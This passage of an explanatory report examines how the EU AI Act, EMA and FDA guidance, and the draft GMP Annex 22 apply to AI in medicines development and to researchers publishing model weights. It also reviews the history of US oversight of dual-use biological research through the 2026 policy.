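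3. EU law already regulates medicines development heavily.
4. New guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, will add oversight specific to AI.
5. Oversight should depend on the AI's role, the stage of development, the effect on judgements about a medicine's benefits and risks, and how closely people supervise the AI.

EFPIA (2024) repeated the exemption claim in an October position paper and asked that oversight of AI in medicines development sit with EMA.

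Article 2(6) exempts AI only if it was developed specifically for science and is used only for science. EFPIA's claim to the exemption relies on "the sole use of these tools" being in medicines R&D, which addresses only the second condition. A company that trains its own network on its own toxicity data to rank its own compounds probably meets both. A company that subscribes to a commercial general-purpose model does not, because the model was not developed specifically for science. The same is true of a university that buys a lung cancer system and uses it only for research. If the company's chemists build a system around the commercial model, whether that system qualifies depends on Pistillo's unsettled argument that a system can qualify separately from its model. EFPIA also cites the pre-market exemption, but that covers research on AI before its release, not drug research that uses finished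 AI.

A medicine is a product, so on Wernick and Meding's strict reading of product-oriented research, hardly any AI in the industry would qualify for the research exemption. Recital 25 seems to mean only AI products, which favours EFPIA, but "R&D" covers very different kinds of work. A search for new targets adds to knowledge whether or not a drug follows. A late trial is run mainly to persuade regulators to authorise a medicine, and an AI that sets doses in that trial also affects the participants, so it is hard to call science its sole purpose. The case for exemption is therefore strongest in early research, where the AI would nearly always be in the lowest tier anyway, and weakest in trials, where some of it could be high-risk.

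Lawyers broadly accept EFPIA's second point. In *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects most AI in the medicines lifecycle to fall outside the high-risk rules. Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou, in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI*, describe the Act as covering only a small subset of AI in the life sciences.

The obvious exception is diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. Trials that measure movement may provide another. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists video analysis in neurology and tools that assess how a drug affects motor function among the AI uses that companies have discussed with regulators. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a system that infers disease stage from a patient's gait as high-risk, so some of these tools could fall under Annex III. Under paragraph 12 of the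 draft, a purchased assistant could also be high-risk if its maker advertises it as suitable for any task, however the drug company uses it.

### A request for clarity, and four cases

In August 2025, Pinsent Masons' *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question* described EFPIA's view as clear and the official position as unclear. Three months later, EFPIA itself asked for clarity in *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025). For that report, the health data company IQVIA interviewed executives and technical experts at large drug companies and recommended that regulators clarify the exemption's scope. The request covers whether companies may run clinical trials with products that do not yet carry CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. This is probably the practical worry, because a trial of a new drug may need a new, unapproved diagnostic tool. The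 Commission still does not seem to have published the guidance it promised on the exemption.

IQVIA described four uses of AI:

- One company analysed stained tumour slides from a mid-stage trial to look for biological signals that a pathologist's single score would miss. The analysis came after the fact and did not influence anyone's treatment.
- A second generated artificial patient records to find out whether they could stand in for a trial's control group.
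- A third built a statistical package, simaerep, which estimates how likely it is that a trial site is under-reporting side effects, so that auditors know where to look.
- A fourth used trained classifiers to screen medical journals for side effects of its drugs.

The slides are the clearest candidate for the exemption, but EFPIA said only that such work "appears to fall under" it, and asked for binding guidance. A year earlier, it had stated without qualification that AI used solely for medicines R&D is exempt.

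IQVIA found that the companies involved legal and ethical reviewers early, documented their data and models, planned for monitoring and trained their staff. It suggested that existing rules already govern many uses of AI well enough. The evidence for that is thin, because EFPIA commissioned the work and only four companies took part, each describing its own practices. The tumour and synthetic-data projects were exploratory, so neither shows how well the arrangements work when a regulator has to rely on the AI.

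The journal-screening case is the most useful because the company changed how much it relied on the AI. The underlying model had previously been a backup check on small medical information requests, used after a person had decided whether a text reported a side effect. In journal screening, the model makes that decision, so the company had good reason to test it again even though it was already validated for the earlier job. The staff who normally do the screening compared its output with their own and reported that it saved time without loss of quality.

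### How much depends on the AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its approach on how a company relies on AI. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), asks a company to define the question it wants to answer and the AI's role in answering it, and to assess the risk. The company then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

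Risk depends on model influence, which is how much the AI contributes relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA works through two invented examples.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in past trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. The model would be the only basis for this decision, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave a participant without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the consequence of an error is also high, which makes the overall risk high.

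Drug B comes in vials, and an AI camera system checks that each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch independently, so the model has little influence and FDA rates the overall risk as medium. FDA judges the consequence without considering the model. A manufacturer can therefore lower the risk by adding independent tests, but not by arguing that its model is good.

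EMA uses similar ideas under different names. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) calls uses "high patient risk" if errors affect safety, and "high regulatory impact" if they substantially affect a regulator's decision, such as measuring the main outcome of a late-stage trial. The two agencies then agreed on ten principles, published as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The second principle is that the amount of validation and oversight should match the AI's context of use and the model risk.

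This approach suits general-purpose models better than the AI Act's test of purpose does. The company assesses how much it is relying on an output when it makes a decision, so nobody has to predict at the start of the work what the output will be for. The assessment does not depend on who built the model or why.

The agencies treat drug discovery differently. FDA's draft guidance excludes it, along with internal tasks, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists the guidance as a draft. The joint principles do not name discovery among the phases they cover. EMA covers discovery and considers the regulatory impact low if poor performance harms only the developer.

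Leaving discovery alone makes sense because a useless compound proposed by an AI costs the company money, and laboratory tests will usually expose the mistake before anybody takes the drug. But this reasoning covers only wrong answers. An AI that correctly designed a harmful protein would raise no concern under either agency's test.

### The rules at each stage

| Stage | What AI might do | Medicines rules for the AI | Likely position under the AI Act |
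|---|---|---|---|
| Target search | Find a molecule worth attacking | None, unless the company uses the result as evidence | Exempt or lowest tier |
| Design | Propose and rank candidates | As for target search | Exempt or lowest tier |
| Pre-clinical tests | Predict toxicity | Company procedures, and Good Laboratory Practice where it applies | Exemption arguable; normally lowest tier |
| Trials | Choose doses, score scans | Good Clinical Practice and statistical guidelines | Exemption doubtful; high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent check or has a listed use |
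| Manufacture | Inspect vials, adjust a process | Good Manufacturing Practice, with Annex 22 in draft | No research exemption; normally lowest tier |
| Safety monitoring | Screen reports of side effects | Good Pharmacovigilance Practice | No research exemption; normally lowest tier |

The first shift from research to regulated evidence can happen without any change to the AI. If a company includes a discovery result in the evidence it submits, EMA expects the result to meet the principles for pre-clinical work and expects the company to review the models and data behind it for bias. This is sensible, but a scientist searching for drug targets does not know which results will be submitted many years later, so a company can meet EMA's condition only if it kept records from the beginning.

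In pre-clinical work, some software predictions already count as evidence. EMA gives the example of ICH M7, an international guideline under which companies submit predictions of whether an impurity could cause mutations. The predictions come from a statistical model, which may use machine learning, and a rule-based expert system. A model that helps design the first study in humans needs more scrutiny, because an error could injure a volunteer.

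Clinical trials have the strictest rules. For a late-stage trial that will decide whether a medicine is authorised, EMA expects the company to test a high-impact model on newly collected data first. The company must then freeze the model and document it in the statistical plan before anyone learns which patients received the drug. The model may not learn during the trial. If the company makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the results count as exploratory, not confirmatory.

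These European Medicines Agency (EMA) requirements are hard to meet with a purchased general-purpose model. When the stakes are high and EMA has not already approved the method for that use, it may ask for the full model architecture, development logs and training data. If the model comes from a third party, EMA expects its maker to have supplied these details through qualification, a process in which the agency assesses a method for a particular use. Few sellers of commercial models are likely to do this for one customer's trial.

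EFPIA calls the demand for full disclosure disproportionate. It points out that AI suppliers treat their code and training data as trade secrets, that a drug company may have no right to share them, and that EMA's transparency policies could lead to publication. The objection is reasonable for a model that plays a small part, but much weaker for one that alone decides who stays in hospital, because a regulator needs some way to check such a model. Confidential inspection would address the fear of publication, but it would not help a company that never had the information. Specialised tools, at least, can be qualified. EMA says it published a favourable opinion in 2025 on AIM-NASH, which uses AI to measure disease activity in a liver condition.

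Rules for side-effect monitoring are looser. EMA accepts models that keep learning as new reports arrive, provided the company validates and monitors them. If a follow-up study is a condition of the medicine's authorisation, the company may have to freeze its models, as it would in a late-stage trial. EMA's guidance on AI in clinical development and safety monitoring was still only planned in May 2026.

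### The manufacturing draft and its critics

Regulators have proposed rules for medicines manufacturing that depend on the type of AI model. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international scheme for medicines inspectors, jointly consulted on *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the Good Manufacturing Practice guidelines. It covers AI with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these critical applications, it would allow only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models would be excluded, but companies could use them in less critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking the output.

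The reason for the ban is that a manufacturer tests a model before use, and the test is most informative if the model behaves the same way afterwards. The draft also requires that a model perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and that the people who trained it never had access to the test data.

LifeFactFuture, a Finnish life sciences consortium, opposed "black and white categorical bans" in *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*. It warned that the draft annex would put European organisations at a disadvantage against competitors in regions such as the United States, and asked for room to use AI in research and development. The request about research and development falls outside the draft, which applies only to manufacturing. The objection to a categorical ban is stronger, because the draft would keep language models out of critical applications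 however much independent checking was done, whereas under FDA's approach the Drug B manufacturer lowers its risk by measuring samples independently.

EMA acknowledged in *Good manufacturing practice*, its notice of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. It asked experts how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag bad output) can prevent invented data, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

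Human oversight can fail even when reviewers do their job. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified manufacturing faults by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. The error could not be seen in any single report, but a periodic review found that the tool had never rated a fault at one site above medium, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it scored faults low when it did not find words such as "sterile".

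That case undermines the idea that a language model becomes safe once a person approves each output, but it also weakens the argument for static, deterministic classifiers, which could make exactly the same mistake. The client proposed a more useful remedy, which was to require a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. Regulators had received about 1,300 comments on it, and in February EMA expected a final text by the end of the year.

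### The enzyme candidates

The microbiology group's ranked list is discovery work. The drug company makes the top enzymes and tests whether they kill bacteria, and from then on its evidence is laboratory measurements. Even if the agent gave bad reasons for ranking an enzyme first, the tests would still show whether the enzyme works. The company need not mention the ranking to a regulator, and if it doesn't, the medicines rules for AI would not affect the group.

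Suppose the company uses the group's fine-tuned model to predict which enzymes will provoke a dangerous immune reaction. If it uses the predictions only to choose which enzyme to test in animals first, the risk is low. If it uses them to set the first dose in human volunteers, the patient risk is high under EMA's approach. FDA would probably rate both the model's influence and the decision's consequence as high if no other evidence supported the dose. The AI Act would add little unless the model also guided the treatment of individual patients, which could make it a medical device.

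The company would then have to show how the model was developed. The group holds the fine-tuning data and logs, but the original developer holds the rest and may not have published it. The open weights have one advantage over the commercial model that the group used first, which is that the company can keep an exact copy throughout a trial, while a vendor can update or withdraw its model partway through.

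In the factory, the draft Annex 22 would bar an agent built on a language model from deciding whether a batch of the enzyme is fit for release. It would allow an image classifier to check the vials if the company froze the model and tested it properly.

Because the group can't know which of these uses, if any, the company will choose, it should save the exact weights, the training data, the agent's instructions and the ranked lists as it goes. The group and the company should also agree in their contract on who may see these records.

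## Publishing and sharing research models

Posting the fine-tuned weights online, as the microbiology group plans to do, can change its legal position even if its earlier work was exempt. Machine learning researchers routinely post code and models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside a paper. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wernick and Meding argue that doing so can bring work under the AI Act that the research exemptions would otherwise have covered.

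### How a free download can make a scientist a provider

Under Article 3(10), a developer makes a model available on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. Wernick and Meding say a download link or cloud access can be enough, citing the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. The developer's location does not matter, so a laboratory in Seoul that offers its model to Europeans is treated the same as one in Lyon.

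The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model is released, and Wernick and Meding read the one in Article 2(6) as not covering publication. The high-risk duties can also apply to a web demo, because its interface turns the model into an AI system.

Wernick and Meding doubt that uploading a model is part of doing research, though one could argue that it is, since other scientists need the model to check the results. Their doubt rests partly on the Oxford dictionary, which defines research as investigation, and the investigation is over by the time of the upload. The dictionary is weak support for their view, and the wording of Article 2(6) is a better argument for it.

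Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, whom Pistillo quotes, reached the same result by different reasoning. They wrote in 2023 that a system "released into the wild" probably no longer has science as its sole purpose. If only scientists could download the system, its release would still fail Wernick and Meding's test but might pass one based on purpose.

Losing the exemption matters only if the Act imposes duties on that kind of AI. Most research models are neither general-purpose nor part of a banned or high-risk system, and researchers can post them without much concern. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, document its data and design choices, and keep it accurate, robust and secure. A laboratory whose only expert on the system was a doctoral student who has since graduated would struggle to do any of this. Releasing a system does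 not make the earlier research unlawful, but the documentation covers choices the researchers made long before the release, so a group that kept no records will have difficulty producing it.

Fines can reach €35 million for banned systems and €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules. Lawmakers had companies in mind, but universities can be fined too. Wernick and Meding think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement, and they worry more that cautious legal departments will stop scientists from publishing.

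### Objections to this reading

Freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU, so one could argue that the Act's silence about publication should not count against researchers. Wernick and Meding answer that lawmakers protected that right through the exemptions, which do not mention publishing. But courts interpret unclear wording in light of fundamental rights, so the right could still help decide what an ambiguous term means.

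Another objection is that the Act is product-safety law and research results are not finished products. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights, which a research system can harm as easily as a commercial one. They add that nobody can say when an AI system is finished, since it may keep adapting after release. The second point is weak because many systems never change after release.

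Some people would welcome rules on what scientists may publish. Wernick and Meding agree that scientists should not publish certain systems, but they object that the Act's duties were written for manufacturers and do not help identify those systems. A law restricting what scientists may publish would need safeguards designed for research.

The objection most likely to succeed is that a scientist who gives a model away is not engaged in commercial activity. Under the *Blue Guide*, supply is commercial if it happens in a business-related context. This is judged case by case, using factors such as how regularly the product is supplied, its characteristics and the supplier's intentions. A non-profit organisation can meet the test, but occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist does not.

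Wernick and Meding read "commercial" broadly enough to include professional work. They argue that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the law, because public authorities can be providers and many high-risk uses are in government. They also note that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity only for deployers.

The argument about public authorities is weaker than it seems. An agency that builds software to score benefit claims and uses it has put a system into service, and the definition of that term does not mention commerce. The rules would therefore still cover the agency if "commercial" were read narrowly, and the narrow reading would mainly help people who give AI away. The lawmakers also used "professional" when they defined deployers, so they presumably meant something else by "commercial".

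The European Commission seems to lean towards the researchers, since its guidelines on general-purpose models treat models trained purely for research by non-commercial groups as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* goes further, placing non-commercial development and much scientific work on general-purpose models outside the Act. Hugging Face wrote that guide with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, as MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025) reported. Hugging Face's business depends on people uploading models, so its view is hardly neutral.

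The narrow reading of "commercial" is probably right for a student who posts one model with a thesis, but it is much less safe for an institute with industrial sponsors that releases a model every few months. The more closely a machine-learning group follows the custom of posting a model with every paper, the more regular its supply becomes, and the less safely it can rely on the narrow reading.

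### Where the open-source exceptions stop

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are banned, high-risk or subject to the transparency duties. A laboratory that posts a harmless image-sorting program can rely on this exclusion, but it would rarely have had many obligations without it.

The exception is narrower for general-purpose models. An open licence removes only the documentation duties, so providers must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

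CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions for the open-source exemption: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public weights, architecture and information on use. Publishing the weights alone is therefore not enough. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use, or forbids redistribution, does not count as open source, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

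Some researchers may wrongly assume they qualify for the exception. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, suggest that publishers on Hugging Face may be relying on it without meeting its conditions. They did not test this directly, but they cite earlier work which found that only 37.8% of models there declared a machine-readable licence. Someone who posts a model without a licence has not given others permission to modify it.

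### Testing outside the laboratory

A provider can also test a system outside the laboratory without publishing it. The pre-market exemption does not cover real-world testing, so a provider that tests a high-risk system on people must either meet the conditions in Article 60 or use a regulatory sandbox.

Article 60 requires consent, official approval and a written testing plan, and it lets participants withdraw at any time. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Meszaros and colleagues describe such a test as putting a system into service in a controlled environment. A doctor cannot rely on a system's predictions when treating a patient until the system has reached that stage or lawfully gone on the market.

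A public demo could amount to a test of this kind. Suppose a university group builds a program that infers the stage of a disease from a person's gait, a use that the Commission's draft guidelines treat as high-risk. The group puts the program on a website, invites visitors to upload videos of themselves walking, and uses the videos to measure its accuracy. The group is then testing the system for its intended purpose on people who have not given informed consent. A demo that plays recorded examples would show readers of the paper much the same thing without this problem.

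### Three ways to publish with less risk

Researchers could publish only a model's weights, without a system around them. The Act's high-risk duties apply to providers of systems, so they would fall on whoever later builds a diagnostic tool on the weights. This works well for a specialised medical model but does not help with a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates directly. Wernick and Meding also warn that some repositories may turn an uploaded model into a system. Publishing the weights can also be less safe than offering a demo, because a laboratory can switch off a demo or filter its answers but cannot control weights that other people have downloaded.

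Providers can also state that a release is for scientific research. This could keep a system out of the high-risk tier, and anyone who later gave it a high-risk purpose would take over the provider's duties. Wernick and Meding suggest labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications". The label alone would not be enough, because under the Commission's draft guidelines the limits should be consistent across all of a provider's materials. Wernick and Meding would not extend this defence to systems that pose obvious dangers, and they doubt that it works for general-purpose models, whose classification does not depend on a stated purpose.

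Finally, a licence can forbid certain uses. Nobody knows how far a licence would protect a researcher from liability. A research-only licence also conflicts with the open-source exceptions, so a university that adds one to a new general-purpose model strengthens its claim to a scientific purpose but loses its relief from the documentation duties.

According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission's guidelines accept open-source licences with reasonable safety terms restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A laboratory could therefore keep its open-source status if it forbade work on weapons, but not if it forbade commercial use. It can also describe the intended scientific use in the model's documentation and leave the licence open, which is probably the best arrangement for most groups.

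Wernick and Meding want the Commission to issue an authoritative interpretation that settles these points, including whether disclaimers and licences work. They would extend the Act's concessions for small companies to researchers who do have duties.

### Building AI and using it

Much of the advice scientists receive is about using AI. The duties in the table fall on different people, and one researcher can have duties from several rows.

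| What the researcher does | Usual position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Uses a purchased model to analyse data | Deployer: must support staff in understanding the AI, with further duties only for certain uses |
| Describes a model in a paper but keeps it in the laboratory | No duties from the paper; the exemptions may cover the model |
| Posts the weights of a narrow, specialised model | Normally no duties |
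| Posts a new general-purpose model | Provider, if this is commercial activity: copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation unless the licence is open |
| Hosts a chatbot demo | Provider of a system, if this is commercial activity: must tell visitors that they are dealing with AI and mark its output |

The guidelines for the European Research Area (ERA), the EU's framework for coordinating research policy, concern the use of generative AI. Under the fourth edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), researchers and their institutions remain accountable for the work, confidentiality is non-negotiable, and researchers should disclose their use of AI. The guidelines are not binding and do not replace legislation. The Commission's notice of 16 October, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative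 AI in research* (2026), describes the fourth edition as the most comprehensive update so far. The edition adds advice on agents and expands the advice on AI in peer review and the evaluation of funding proposals.

The microbiology group would find the guidelines useful when it runs its agent. The May 2026 edition, for instance, warned researchers against uploading unpublished work to an outside service without assurances that nobody will reuse it. But such advice does not help anyone decide whether posting a model makes them a provider.

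University associations have also focused on use. In Times Higher Education's *Looming EU AI act could force universities to ‘change everything’* (2026), Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association warned that academics who informally grade work with tools such as ChatGPT could breach the Act. His concern is reasonable, since grading is a listed high-risk use, but it does not concern publishing research.

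Rules at leading conferences put competing pressures on authors. ICML's research ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act, while NeurIPS encourages authors to publish their models and code. Wernick and Meding describe release as a requirement in their conclusion, which overstates their evidence. An author who cannot meet a provider's duties can usually still publish the paper and withhold the model, though this makes the work harder to reproduce.

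### What researchers seem to know

No survey measures how well scientists understand the exemptions. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) questioned 15 professionals, a third of them from research. Eleven (73%) were working on projects that the Act affects and five (33%) in high-risk contexts, but these figures don't show how well they understood the Act. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) reports on a workshop where many participants offered no view on what the Act would mean for them, though they knew they would need time to work out how far research is exempt.

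Two surveys of health workers in Romania found larger differences. *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Literacy, Governance Readiness, and Adoption Intentions in Romanian Healthcare* reports that 25.7% of respondents were familiar with the AI Act and 69.7% with the GDPR. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, which surveyed a single centre, reports 24.8% and 67.9%. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and few are likely to build AI, so the results are weak evidence about machine-learning laboratories. They are consistent with Wernick and Meding's expectation that researchers will learn about the AI Act slowly, as they did with the GDPR.

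In a survey of 217 universities by the European University Association's council for doctoral education, a quarter did not know whether their doctoral candidates used AI, and only a small proportion were drawing up guidelines (Times Higher Education, *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students*, 2026).

In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million Hugging Face repository cards, the pages that describe each model, data set or demo. Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long, and some of these statements just passed responsibility to users. Nine cards contained claims that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. In one of the nine, the Commission's indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations was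 presented as part of the Act.

These numbers are not evidence that millions of people are breaking the law, because most of the models are probably too small or too specialised to trigger any duties, and the search counted only English cards that named the Act. A few developers have responded to the Act. For example, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew them partly to prepare for its requirements.

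Other users do not reliably catch violations either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions alleging a violation, ten of them started by one person. Other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases.

### Before the group posts its weights

The microbiology group's best protection is that its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original training compute, so the group probably does not count as the provider of a general-purpose model. The duties for the model stay with the original developer. The group should not rely on the research exemption, which was doubtful for this model even before any upload. It also should not rely on being non-commercial, because it supplies a drug company with candidates, and a regulator could see that as a business context.

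The group should check that the original licence allows it to share a modified version, and post the weights without a demo. The model card should name the original model, give both compute figures, describe the fine-tuning data and state that the model is for ranking antibacterial enzymes. It should also rule out the listed high-risk uses, and the group should repeat that wording wherever it describes the model.

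The group should choose an open licence with a narrow ban on harmful uses, if the original licence permits that. A research-only licence would keep the drug company from using the model without a separate agreement. It would also leave the group without the open-source exception if a regulator later decided that the fine-tuning had changed the model enough to make the group a provider.

The AI Act would probably not prevent the group from posting the weights, but the group still has to decide whether it should. One member already worries that a result could help somebody do harm, and the model that ranked that enzyme might help a stranger find it again. The group could not recall the copies after the upload. It should postpone the upload until someone with biosecurity expertise has looked at both the result and the model, and ask the same person before it sends the weights to its partner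 in New York.

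## Reviewing research for misuse: what biology's rules tried

Biologists had to judge research with no settled use long before AI regulators did. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm, so reviewers have to consider more than the scientist's intentions. The United States has a long, well-documented record of such reviews and has rewritten its rules several times, moving between lists of dangerous organisms and open-ended questions about what an experiment might lead to.

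### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had modified mousepox to make mice infertile, hoping to control mouse plagues, but the new strain unexpectedly killed mice, even vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, still cites the worry that terrorists could do something similar with smallpox.

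A 2004 report from the US National Academies, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee, named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review: those that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resist treatment, make it more harmful, help it spread, widen the range of species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The list named no organisms, and the committee left the job of spotting such experiments mainly to scientists and their universities' biosafety committees.

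In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both studies, but the government's biosecurity advisory board did not see them until the manuscripts were finished. In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted on an export licence for Fouchier's paper, and both papers were published by the end of June.

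The dispute showed that review should start before a paper reaches a journal. By that point the altered virus exists, several people know how to make it, and the only decision left is what to publish.

The White House issued its first dual-use policy in the same week as the board's second vote. The policy moved the review to the funding stage, and a project needed closer scrutiny only if it involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and one of seven listed effects. In 2014 a companion policy gave universities and other institutions the same task of reviewing research in their own laboratories (Federal Register, 2014).

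The list of 15 included no coronaviruses, so in October 2014 the government went beyond it and paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. These experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, in which scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review proposals to enhance pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

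In May 2024 the White House merged these rules into the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). A replacement followed in July 2026.

| Policy | Agents covered | Effects covered | Reviewer above the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven | The funding agency |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen that an experiment enhances enough to threaten a pandemic | Easier spread or worse disease | A panel in the health department |
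| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Regulated agents and toxins, and most others that need high containment | Nine | The funding agency |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential | Four | A panel in the department that funds the work |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seven | One body for the whole government |

### The 2024 procedure, step by step

The 2024 policy has the most fully worked-out procedure:

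1. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, compares the proposal with the lists of agents and effects.
2. The investigator sends the proposal to the funding agency and flags any possible match.
3. The agency judges the scientific merit. If it is considering paying for the work, it tells the institution.
4. A review committee at the institution confirms or corrects the investigator's classification, and the agency checks the result.
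5. The committee weighs the risks against the benefits and drafts a risk mitigation plan with the investigator.
6. For Category 1, the agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks. For Category 2, it first gets a recommendation from a panel of specialists in its department. The experiments cannot start until the agency approves the plan.
7. If a project already under way turns out to match the lists, the investigator stops, tells the agency and the institution, and begins the assessment then.

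A project falls in Category 1 only if it matches the lists and the institution or the agency also concludes that somebody could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

A mitigation plan covers how scientists do the work and how they communicate it. According to GAO, officials at the Food and Drug Administration said a plan can change the experiment's design, add safety or security measures, or require tests of whether existing treatments still work against the altered organism.

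Reviewers were to review approved work again on a schedule. COGR, an association of American research institutions, lists annual reports to NIH for Category 1, reports every six months for Category 2, and a yearly assurance that the institution is complying. Investigators also had to keep assessing their own work between reviews.

The investigator's first check matters a great deal because a project that nobody flags may never reach the committee. The investigator decides what to flag by judging which effects are "reasonably anticipated". The U.S. Government defined these as effects that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excluded those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This standard is sensible for a proposal, but it would not have caught mousepox, an unlisted virus that did something its makers did not expect. Step 7 is meant to cover unexpected results,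 but it also depends on a match with the lists.

The 2024 policy put computational work in a section of voluntary guidance, along with advice on organisms outside the lists. A group that designed an organism on a computer did not have to tell a reviewer until it planned to make the organism.

### What is in force in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Meanwhile, NIH ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and those with inadequate oversight, suspended it everywhere else, and told grant holders to review their ongoing work, according to the notice the University of Maine quoted to its researchers.

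The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes closely follow the effects in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the list of agents. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life.

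Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes but isn't the banned kind can still get funding. The investigator must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If a proposal might meet one, the institution's review committee, which needs at least five expert members, completes a risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. A single review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The plan's purpose is now to show how the scientists will avoid the banned research, whereas under the 2024 policy a plan could make that research acceptable.

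The 2026 policy has stricter rules for unexpected results. An investigator whose work may have become banned research must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Committees recheck approved projects at least once a year. The central body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which investigators reported no problem. If a banned result is not recognised and reported, the scientist and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

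Little of this system seems to be operating yet. NIH's notice announcing the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept possible gain-of-function work on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days to publish their instructions, but its implementation section gives them 120. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and NIH's earlier pause as in effect.

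As of December 2026, the July policy is the governing text, but the 2025 suspension is what affects laboratories in practice. Older laws on licensing possession of the most dangerous agents still apply. NIH has also drafted a replacement for its biosafety guidelines that would cover all biohazards, not only genetic engineering. The comment period for NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) closed on 19 October, but the draft is not final.

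### How much review there was

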